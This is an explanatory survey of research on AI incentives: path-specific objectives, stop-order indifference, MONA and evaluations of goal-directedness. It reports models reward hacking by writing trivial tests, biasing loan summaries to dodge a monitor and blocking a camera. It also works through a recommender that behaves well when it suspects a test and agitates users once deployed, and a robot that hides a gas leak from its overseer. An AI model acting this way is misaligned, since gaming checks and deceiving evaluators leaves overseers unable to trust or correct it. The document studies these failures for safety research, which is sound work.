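A more recent paper, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, makes it easier to build models from smaller ones by letting a model have inputs with no specified distribution, which another model can supply. For example, suppose a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Each period has its own model, and savings from the first are an input to the second. The consumer can't affect savings in the second model alone, but in the combined model savings lie on a path from first-period spending to second-period utility, so an ICI on savings becomes possible.

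The paper also shows that one can solve the second period first and then replace it with a function that gives the value of any amount saved. This makes the calculation easier, but it removes second-period spending from the diagram of the first period, much as the Q-learner's estimate removed the next state. An analyst who wants a full list of incentives therefore needs the combined model, even if they use the shorter one to find the optimal policy. The paper leaves models with several agents, and methods for fitting models to data, to later work.

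*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns a structural causal model into a game in which each move is an intervention on one of the agents' variables. An analyst can then study the causal effects of the agents' strategies, but must first supply the causal model and decide which of its variables belong to agents.

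## Designing objectives that remove unwanted incentives

Designers who find an unwanted instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a variable before training a system can change the objective so that no path leads from the system's decision through that variable to its utility. The system may still be able to affect the variable, but doing so no longer helps it increase its utility.

Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks with predicted ones in the recommender's objective. A separately trained model of the user's preferences estimates how many clicks each post would get, and the system maximizes that estimate. In the worked example, users start out calm, so the model predicts 4 clicks for apolitical posts and 3 for political ones. The system shows apolitical posts, as its designers want. The redesign removes the ICI on users' influenced opinions but leaves one on predicted clicks,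 so the system still has an incentive to pick posts that users like.

The predictions must describe users whose opinions the system hasn't changed (see "How the answer depends on the way the model is drawn"). Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it without having read the earlier posts.

### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* turns this idea into a general method that divides the agent's environment into a robust part and a delicate part. A part is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and an agent that deliberately tries to influence it can easily do harm.

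Rewards can be hard to specify. People may have no agreed ranking of the possible states, or may think it wrong to write one down, as with political views. Designers may have a ranking in mind but doubt they can describe it correctly. They may be unable to enforce it, since an agent that alters the program that calculates its reward may also remove the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid some rewards. For instance, using a trading system that tries to move the market price may be market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

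Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The paper's analogy is a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. Stability matters because the redesigned agent can still change the delicate state as a side effect (see "Harm to what the principal values without any incentive"). Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already face influences from many directions. However, stability is much harder to prove than to disprove, since one harmful case is enough to disprove it.

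### Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. To leave out effects that pass through the delicate state, designers take three steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as showing apolitical posts.
2. Work out how the delicate state would have developed under the default action.
3. Score each available action by the utility it would produce if the delicate state had developed that way and everything else responded to the action as usual.

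In symbols, the score of action a is the expected value of U_{a, Z_ā}, where Z is the delicate state and ā is the default action. In the recommender example, apolitical posts would have left everyone calm, so political posts score 3 and apolitical posts score 4. If the agent will make more decisions later, the designers assume a policy for them, so that only the current action varies.

An agent trained on this score behaves as if it were maximizing utility in an altered model, where the delicate state has no incoming arrows from the agent's action or from anything the action affects. No path therefore runs from the decision through the delicate state to utility, which rules out an ICI on that state. If the designers estimate the default badly, the agent may choose badly, but it still has no incentive to influence the delicate state as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent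 does.

The arrows leading out of the delicate state remain, so the agent can still respond to the state it finds. The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores each action as if the person stayed put. This makes the short path worthless, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

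In one version, the path-specific agent makes a random move a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then uses the clear path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. If the true score subtracts 11 for pushing the person, the ordinary agent scores −1, while the path-specific agent scores 1, or 0.9 with the random moves.

### Choosing the default

In the recommender example, the default action doesn't affect which posts the system prefers, because agitation adds the same number of clicks to both kinds. It would if agitation added more clicks to one kind. Suppose political posts get 3 clicks from calm users and 7 from agitated ones, while apolitical posts get 4 from either group. As before, political posts agitate half the users.

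| Default action | Score of political posts | Score of apolitical posts | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 3 | 4 | Apolitical posts |
| Political posts | 5 | 4 | Political posts |

If the default is political posts, the system treats the agitation as given and picks posts that suit agitated users. It then agitates half of its users, just as a system that maximized real clicks would. Neither row has an ICI on opinion, so checking for one would not reveal that the designers chose a bad default.

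*Path-Specific Objectives* recommends simulating a policy that the designers trust to get the default for the delicate state. If they can't simulate the whole system, they can assume a rule for how the state usually changes, or hold it at its current value. Holding it fixed is simplest and suits a state that changes little by itself. The predicted-click recommender holds the state fixed by evaluating every post with a frozen model of the user.

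### Scores that experiments cannot measure

Designers can often estimate a path-specific score by experiment if the effects take only one time step. Over longer periods, experiments alone generally can't determine it. Suppose the posts affect how long users stay on a site. A longer stay leads to more clicks, but it also exposes users to arguments that change their opinions, and those opinions affect clicks too. The designers want to count the extra clicks from a longer stay, except those caused by changes in opinion.

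To calculate this, they would need to know how long a user stays after seeing the actual posts, for the direct effect on clicks, and how long the same user would have stayed after seeing the default posts, for the effect on opinion. No experiment can measure both for the same person at once. *Path-Specific Objectives* cites a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that identifies variables like length of stay as the source of the problem. The action affects these variables, which then affect utility along some paths that count and others that don't.

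Designers who train a system in a simulator can build in the independence assumptions needed to calculate the score. Outside a simulator, they may have to settle for bounds or for one of the simpler defaults. These still remove the ICI, but the agent may then maximize something other than the effect its designers intended.

### Early tests on recommenders

Besides the ice-cream example, *Path-Specific Objectives* tested the method in a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network chooses what to show and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click come back more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours recommenders that make their users more predictable.

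The 2022 paper treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, on the grounds that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by giving good recommendations. It changed the score that decides which recommenders survive so that it used preferences from one of three defaults: users' initial preferences, an assumed rule of gradual change, or the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions reduced preference drift by similar amounts, though the random default reduced it slightly more. Accuracy and loyalty growth were about the same as with the original score, and training took less than 15% longer.

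Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The simulated users grow more interested in anything they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them the same topic changes their preferences faster than a random one. Preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable. An earlier remedy, moving recommenders between groups of users, improved accuracy and at first reduced drift, but eventually led to more drift than no remedy.

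In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring a recommender's effect on users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how preferences would develop under a new system. In simulations, its predictions were almost as good as those made using the true rules of preference change. For comparison, they defined "natural" shifts as the changes that would occur if users received random recommendations.

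The measure of how far a recommender departs from these shifts is the engagement its items get minus the engagement the same items would have had under natural preferences. By this measure, a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement did 35% worse than a short-sighted one that optimized only for the next recommendation. The short-sighted recommender did 40% worse than one with a penalty for shifting preferences. Even short-sighted systems can therefore change users in ways their designers may not want.

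Subtracting the measured shift as a penalty can give the same score as a path-specific objective. In the original recommender example, political posts get 5.5 clicks, but would get 3 from users who had stayed calm. If calm is the natural state, the measured shift is 2.5. Subtracting all of it leaves 3, the path-specific score. Subtracting less than 60% leaves more than 4, so the system would still show political posts. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the two approaches don't match exactly, because users' changed preferences also affect which items they pick. The researchers' approach also penalizes any harmless change that natural shifts don't include.

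### Indifference to instructions

Designers can also treat a human's instruction as the delicate variable. An agent that gains nothing by influencing a stop order has no reason to prevent one. Carey and Everitt compare two ways to do this. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward when it receives a stop order, so that it expects to do equally well with or without one. Causal indifference evaluates each plan as if someone outside the model had decided whether to give the order, which makes it a kind of path-specific objective.

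Suppose a warehouse robot sorts 100 parcels on a normal day and receives a stop order on one day in ten. If it receives the order, it scores 100 for stopping and 0 for carrying on. It can stop only if it oiled its brake that morning, which takes as long as sorting one parcel.

| Robot's choice | Score without an order | Score after an order, before compensation | Expected score with utility indifference | Expected score with causal indifference |
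|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil the brake | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99.1 |
| Leave the brake dry | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

Under utility indifference, compensation cancels any advantage of being ready for an order, so the robot leaves the brake dry. For the same reason, it has no incentive to ensure that any helper robots it builds can be stopped. Causal indifference solves both problems by fixing the chance of an order at 10% in the calculation, so the robot prepares for an order but gains nothing by making one more or less likely.

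Neither method gives the robot a reason to keep its overseer informed. Suppose the robot notices a gas leak, and the overseer would order it to stop if they knew. Reporting the leak takes as long as sorting one parcel. Under causal indifference, the calculation uses a 10% chance of a stop order whether or not the robot reports the leak. This removes the robot's reason to mislead the overseer, but also its reason to tell them the truth. Since reporting would only mean sorting one fewer parcel, the robot stays silent.

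Path-specific objectives have the same limitation. Suppose half of a recommender's users arrive agitated by something they read elsewhere, and fact-checks would calm them down. Before counting any effect on opinion, fact-checks get 3.5 clicks and ordinary posts get 4. A path-specific recommender shows ordinary posts, even if its designers want users to be calmer. To change this, the designers would have to reward it for calming users, which would restore the ICI on opinion and require them to say which opinions are better. Treating opinions as delicate was meant to avoid that judgment.

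### Optimizing one step at a time

Path-specific objectives require designers to decide in advance which variables are delicate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that instead removes the incentive to influence anything beyond the current step. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, using at least two steps that work only in combination.

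An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its effect on the sum of all future rewards. A MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer judges how useful the action will be later on, without seeing its results. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

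In the two-day recommender from "How the answer depends on the way the model is drawn", agitation adds 1.5 clicks a day and lasts until the second day. An ordinary system shows political posts on the first day, which loses 0.25 clicks that day and gains 0.75 the next. A MONA system compares first-day clicks, 3.75 for political posts and 4 for apolitical ones, and shows apolitical posts. An introduction to a new hobby might get 3.8 clicks on the first day and make later posts more useful. If the overseer sees this and adds 0.5 in approval, the introduction scores 4.3 and the system shows it.

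Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to compare the two kinds of agent. For an ordinary agent, paths run from each action through every later state and reward to the agent's utility, so the diagram admits an ICI on all those states and rewards. For a MONA agent, the diagram admits an ICI only on the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent may therefore still try to make a bad action look good to the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the original recommender example, agitation increases clicks on the same day, so an agent that optimized only that day's clicks would still show political posts.

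### MONA in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two of which used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each setting, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same step-by-step feedback but differed in whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

The first task was to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. The model earned a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

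In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers made the correct answer depend entirely on nationality, while a decision based on the applicant's cash flow matched the correct answer 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

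The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. Both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties for mentioning nationality. But when the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to use that tone when deciding.

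The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task once it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. Agents that planned only one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended, while those that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. MONA also worked on an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so its success didn't depend on the agent never discovering that strategy.

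The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions. This setup had restored a causal path from the summary through a later decision to the agent's utility.

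### The cost of short-sightedness

If the overseer's approval perfectly reflects the long-term value of each action, MONA finds the best policy. If it reflects the value of letting an expert take over after that action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In practice, overseers won't recognise every good plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AlphaGo move that looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would have struggled to learn it, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

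Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A MONA agent might still take the first step of a harmful plan because that step looks good by itself. Safety and performance also don't always change smoothly as the agent looks further ahead. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The later paper *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests a trained model as the overseer in the Camera Dropbox grid. In the original project's released data, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time. MONA with perfect approval never led to hacking, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but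 it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at most of what it tries has little opportunity to hack. The result shows that good approval is hard to replace. Heath concludes that the main problem now is building an overseer accurate enough to teach the task without giving the agent something new to exploit.

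### Rewarding honesty

An agent with no reason to mislead people may still not tell them what they need to know, so designers who want honest answers have to reward honesty. But they can reward only what they can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses causal influence diagrams to study an agent that answers questions about variables its developers can't observe. An honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable, but the evaluator can reward only answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

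Suppose an agent predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If the engineer predictably misjudges 10% of them, an honest agent that is always right earns the reward 90% of the time, while an agent that predicts the engineer's verdicts earns it every time. The paper proves that if an agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that is optimal under all conditions will give the evaluator's answer instead of the honest one. This also applies to approval in MONA, where an overseer's predictable mistakes give the agent an incentive to repeat them.

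Perfect marking during training isn't enough either. Suppose the engineer marks every training example correctly but would misjudge some harder ones. An honest agent and one that predicts the engineer's judgement then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method doesn't favour one capable agent over another, it may produce either. Feedback on behaviour alone therefore can't guarantee honesty, though this doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. The argument also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings, which the paper suggests using to provide feedback.

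The argument rests on a more general lemma, that if two goals favour the same policies in every training situation, training may produce an agent that pursues either one. The lemma also affects the redesigned objectives. Suppose designers reward a recommender for predicted clicks, but none of the users in training are persuadable. Real and predicted clicks are then the same, 4 for apolitical posts and 3 for political ones, so a system that learned to pursue real clicks would do just as well in training. If that system knows that half the users it later serves are persuadable, it will show users political posts to get 5.5 clicks. The designers' diagram would correctly show that the training objective creates no ICI on opinion, but the trained system would have one.

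## Inferring incentives and intentions from behaviour

A designer's diagram describes the training objective, but the trained system may pursue something else. Someone examining an existing system may not know its utility function or its beliefs, and can rarely work them out by watching it in one setting.

Suppose the recommender from the first worked example always shows political posts, and nobody knows why. It might be maximizing clicks or the number of agitated users, or it might favour political posts for their own sake. All three explanations predict the same behaviour until someone changes how users respond to posts.

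| What the recommender maximizes | Ordinary conditions | Persuadable users end up agitated whatever it shows | Agitation adds no clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Political (5.5 against 4) | Apolitical (6.5 against 5.5) | Apolitical (4 against 3) |
| Share of users agitated | Political (0.5 against 0) | Either (0.5 against 0.5) | Political (0.5 against 0) |
| Political posts shown | Political | Political | Political |

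### Behavioural intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues use this idea to define intention without referring to the agent's utility or beliefs. They describe a system by its policy oracle, a function Γ that gives the policy the system would follow under each intervention on its environment. Let π be its policy in the ordinary environment M. An observer makes some of π's outcomes certain, whatever the system does, and checks whether the policy changes. The system behaviourally intends to cause those outcomes if

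Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W})

Here the variables in Y take the values they would have had under π, but only in the settings W of the background noise. As in the belief-based definition (see "What an agent intends"), Y and W must be as small as possible.

The third column of the table is a test of this kind. The system that maximizes clicks stops showing political posts once agitation is certain, so it intended to agitate users, whereas the one that favours political posts for their own sake keeps showing them, so it did not intend to. The last column shows what each system does when agitation no longer affects clicks, which tests whether agitation was only a means to clicks.

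Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and belief-based definitions agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximizes expected utility under every intervention, and it must follow π instead of an alternative π' only if π gives it strictly more utility.

The proof starts by noting that making π's own outcomes certain doesn't change π's utility. If the agent then switches to π', π' must now be at least as good as π, because the agent is optimal. That is the belief-based condition for intending those outcomes. Conversely, if the condition holds and π' is strictly better once the outcomes are certain, an optimal agent switches to it. If the two are equally good, the agent switches only because of the second assumption.

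The system that maximizes agitation shows why ties matter. Once persuadable users are sure to be agitated, it is indifferent between political and apolitical posts. Under the second assumption it switches to apolitical posts, which reveals its intention to agitate users. Without that assumption it might keep showing political posts, and the observer would miss that intention.

Under the first assumption, the observer does not need to know the agent's beliefs. An agent that responds optimally to every intervention acts as though it had a correct model of the world, so the observer can use the real environment in place of the agent's model. Without this assumption, the definition is very broad. A thermostat turns off the heating in a room that is already warm, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may apply to anything that adapts,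 and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a utility maximizer.

### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

In their first application, Ward and colleagues reinterpret earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on this version learned to run to the end and ignored coins elsewhere, even one directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not by itself a sufficient reason for running right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level when a coin was directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had intended to get the coin. The test is approximate because putting a coin within easy reach does not quite guarantee that the agent will get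 it whatever it does.

They also tried the definition on the language model GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt that made an outcome certain. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change suggests that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

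In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple". When the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said "monkey", then moved on to bananas. It had adopted an intermediate goal and dropped it once it was met. These were single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how consistently GPT-4 behaved this way.

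In the last test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, they suggest, it may have understood all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, the intention may have been real.

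The difficulty is that a sentence in a prompt fixes an outcome but also gives the model information and can change which of its goals takes priority. One could check for this by adding a sentence that mentions C-4 without making the outcome certain, such as "I have never made C-4." If GPT-4 refused then too, the refusal would show nothing about its intentions. The "apple" conversation was a control of this sort.

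### Reading a changed or unchanged policy

If the theorem's assumptions hold, a change in the policy shows that the outcome was at least part of the agent's reason for acting, but not whether the agent wanted the outcome for its own sake. If the assumptions fail, the policy may have changed only because the agent learned something new from the intervention.

A negative result, in which the policy stays the same, is harder to interpret. Alice, who donated to charity for three benefits, would stop only if two of them were guaranteed anyway, so an observer who tested the benefits one at a time would wrongly conclude that she intended none of them. Testing combinations avoids this error, but ten possible outcomes have 1,023 combinations, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

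The system may also have no information about the intervention. For instance, a recommender with frozen estimates would keep showing political posts even after an intervention made agitation certain. The observer has to inform the system of the intervention or retrain it before an unchanged policy is much evidence about its incentives or intentions.

### Whether capable agents model their world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the demanding assumption that an agent performs well under many changes to its environment without retraining. It proves that in almost every such task, someone who knows the utility function and the agent's best policy under each change can reconstruct the causal graph of everything that influences utility, including its probabilities. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information.

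The method mixes interventions and finds where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a machine is on, and the machine is normally on with probability q, which the observer doesn't know. The observer leaves the machine alone with probability p and otherwise forces it off. The machine is then on with probability p × q, so the best guess switches from "on" to "off" when p × q falls below one half. If the agent switches at p = 0.625, q must be 0.8. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the inferred graph is approximate and may omit weak links.

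Ward and colleagues cite this result when they argue that GPT-4's behaviour reflects a roughly correct causal model. The support is indirect because the theorem covers only tasks, such as classification, in which the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine utility. This leaves out every case in which an agent influences one thing as a means to another. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to those cases.

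Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do consider agents that change their environment. Their agent pursues goals with up to n steps and achieves each at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. An observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

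√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, an observer can estimate it to within 0.1 from the choices of an agent that is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps. An agent that succeeds only half as often as possible allows an equally accurate estimate if it can handle goals of up to 101 steps. The observer repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices are evidence about the probabilities.

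The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the environment with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and stochastic agents, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

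These results have three limits for inferring intentions. They show that an agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They don't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, whose policies need not contain any information about these probabilities. And an agent can be good at many goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, a recommender's incentive to agitate users depends on whether agitation causes clicks or clicks cause agitation, but if both occur in the same step, the recommender might achieve every goal it was given without its policy showing which is true.

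The recovered model also describes the real environment, whereas intention depends on the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if the agent performs well according to that model. For Louis, who ran over his uncle believing him to be a stranger, the method would then recover a model in which his uncle and the man he hit are two different people.

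Even with such a model, an observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on its behaviour in untested environments. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

### Measuring goal-directedness

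The definition of behavioural intention gives a yes or no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly behaviour supports the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a particular utility function. For every level of performance, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take the one that best predicts the system's decisions and compare its predictions with random guesses.

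Suppose a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. The best prediction gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for avoiding a goal as for pursuing it. The robot that leaves the warehouse open would therefore get the highest possible score on its principal's utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance would fix this. A harder problem is that all three explanations of the recommender score 0.69 under ordinary conditions, since each predicts its behaviour perfectly.

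A high score on a variable also may not show whether the system pursues it as an end or as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables blocks every path between a system's decisions and its target, the system scores at least as high on those variables as on the target. If posts affected clicks only by changing opinions, a system that optimized for clicks would score at least as high on opinions as on clicks.

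One test of the measure used a simulated grid where an agent heads for a goal square near a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its moves became more random. An optimal agent's score also fell when the goal grew from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The paper warns that the score depends on which variables the observer includes, and that a low score may mean only that the observer didn't measure what the system cared about.

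Poor performance creates another ambiguity, since a system may fail because it can't do a task or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring a model's abilities on small subtasks. Goal-directedness is then

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

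For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model's measuring ability would allow it to build one 18 cm high. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3.

In March and April 2025, eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted tasks with three to five simulated blocks, with 30 runs of each task per model and number of blocks. In one task, a model could take as many imprecise measurements of the blocks as it liked before stacking the two tallest. Every model took fewer measurements in such tasks than when estimating a height was its only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it"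 improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

These models are no longer current, but the finding is directly relevant to robust optimality. A model that skips a second measurement to save effort may also leave its plan unchanged when an observer makes an outcome certain. The study measured only how hard models pursued the goals in their prompts, so a model that saved effort might have been pursuing some other goal it had acquired in training, such as finishing quickly.

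Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. For instance, it is unclear whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They also point out that agents who react to one another can make the calculations intractable. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. The objection is less damaging to intervention tests, because swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand would distinguish some of these goals, though finer distinctions would always remain untested.

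### Recent experiments on language models

An experiment by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) comes close to the test that Ward and colleagues describe. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model had to fetch a key, and it did so in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model no longer needed the key to reach the goal, and it picked up the key in 17% of runs.

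The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model usually fetched the key to get through the door. The remaining 17% is harder to explain, because the model may have pursued the key as a goal in itself or been distracted by an object that usually matters in such games. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

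Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves from its internal activity. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence could help an observer tell a mistaken belief from an unexpected goal, which is often impossible from behaviour alone.

Changing what a system is promised may have little effect on its behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested two language models on 60 assistant tasks, with 240 runs in total. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources the models could actually use, such as computation, raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Neither result is strong evidence about intention, because a promise in a prompt may not change a model's real objective, and extra resources may improve performance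 just by making the task easier.

### Suspicion of being tested

The main difficulty for all these experiments is that a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with unwanted goals could act as its designers want, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served its goals.

Suppose the click-maximizing recommender assigns probability q to being in a test. In real use, political posts gain it 1.5 clicks per user. In a test, they gain it nothing, and the designers will replace the recommender if they see such posts, which it counts as a loss of 30 clicks per user. It shows political posts only when 1.5 × (1 − q) > 30 × q, or when q is below about 4.8%. If q is 50% in tests and 1% in real use, the recommender will pass every test by withholding political posts, then show them in real use and agitate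 its users.

An intervention test would not expose this system. It shows apolitical posts in the test whether or not agitation is certain, so its policy doesn't change and the observer finds no intention to agitate. The test can fail this way even if the system is optimal throughout, because the observer's diagram leaves out the path from the system's decision through the test result to the system's replacement.

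An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also produce a false positive. For example, a recommender might show political posts for their own sake. If the researchers agitate its users in some conspicuous way, it may detect the test and switch to apolitical posts. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that it had been trying to agitate people.

The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed this or acted on it, so the figure doesn't show that its behaviour in those tests was misleading. But only 4% of cases lacked such thoughts, so it is hard to settle the question by comparing cases with and without them.

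Researchers can guard against false positives by making an equally conspicuous change to something that shouldn't matter to the system. If its behaviour changes then too, a likely cause is that it detected signs of a test. This control doesn't help with a system that behaves well throughout the test. To catch such a system, researchers might search records of ordinary use for cases in which the outcome was already certain. For example, some users arrive agitated by something they read elsewhere, and they click nine times on apolitical posts and eight times on political ones. A recommender that can recognise these users and optimises for clicks will show them apolitical posts, while showing political posts to persuadable users who are still calm. These records involve no test for the system to detect, but users who arrive agitated may differ from the others in ways that also affect what it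 shows them.
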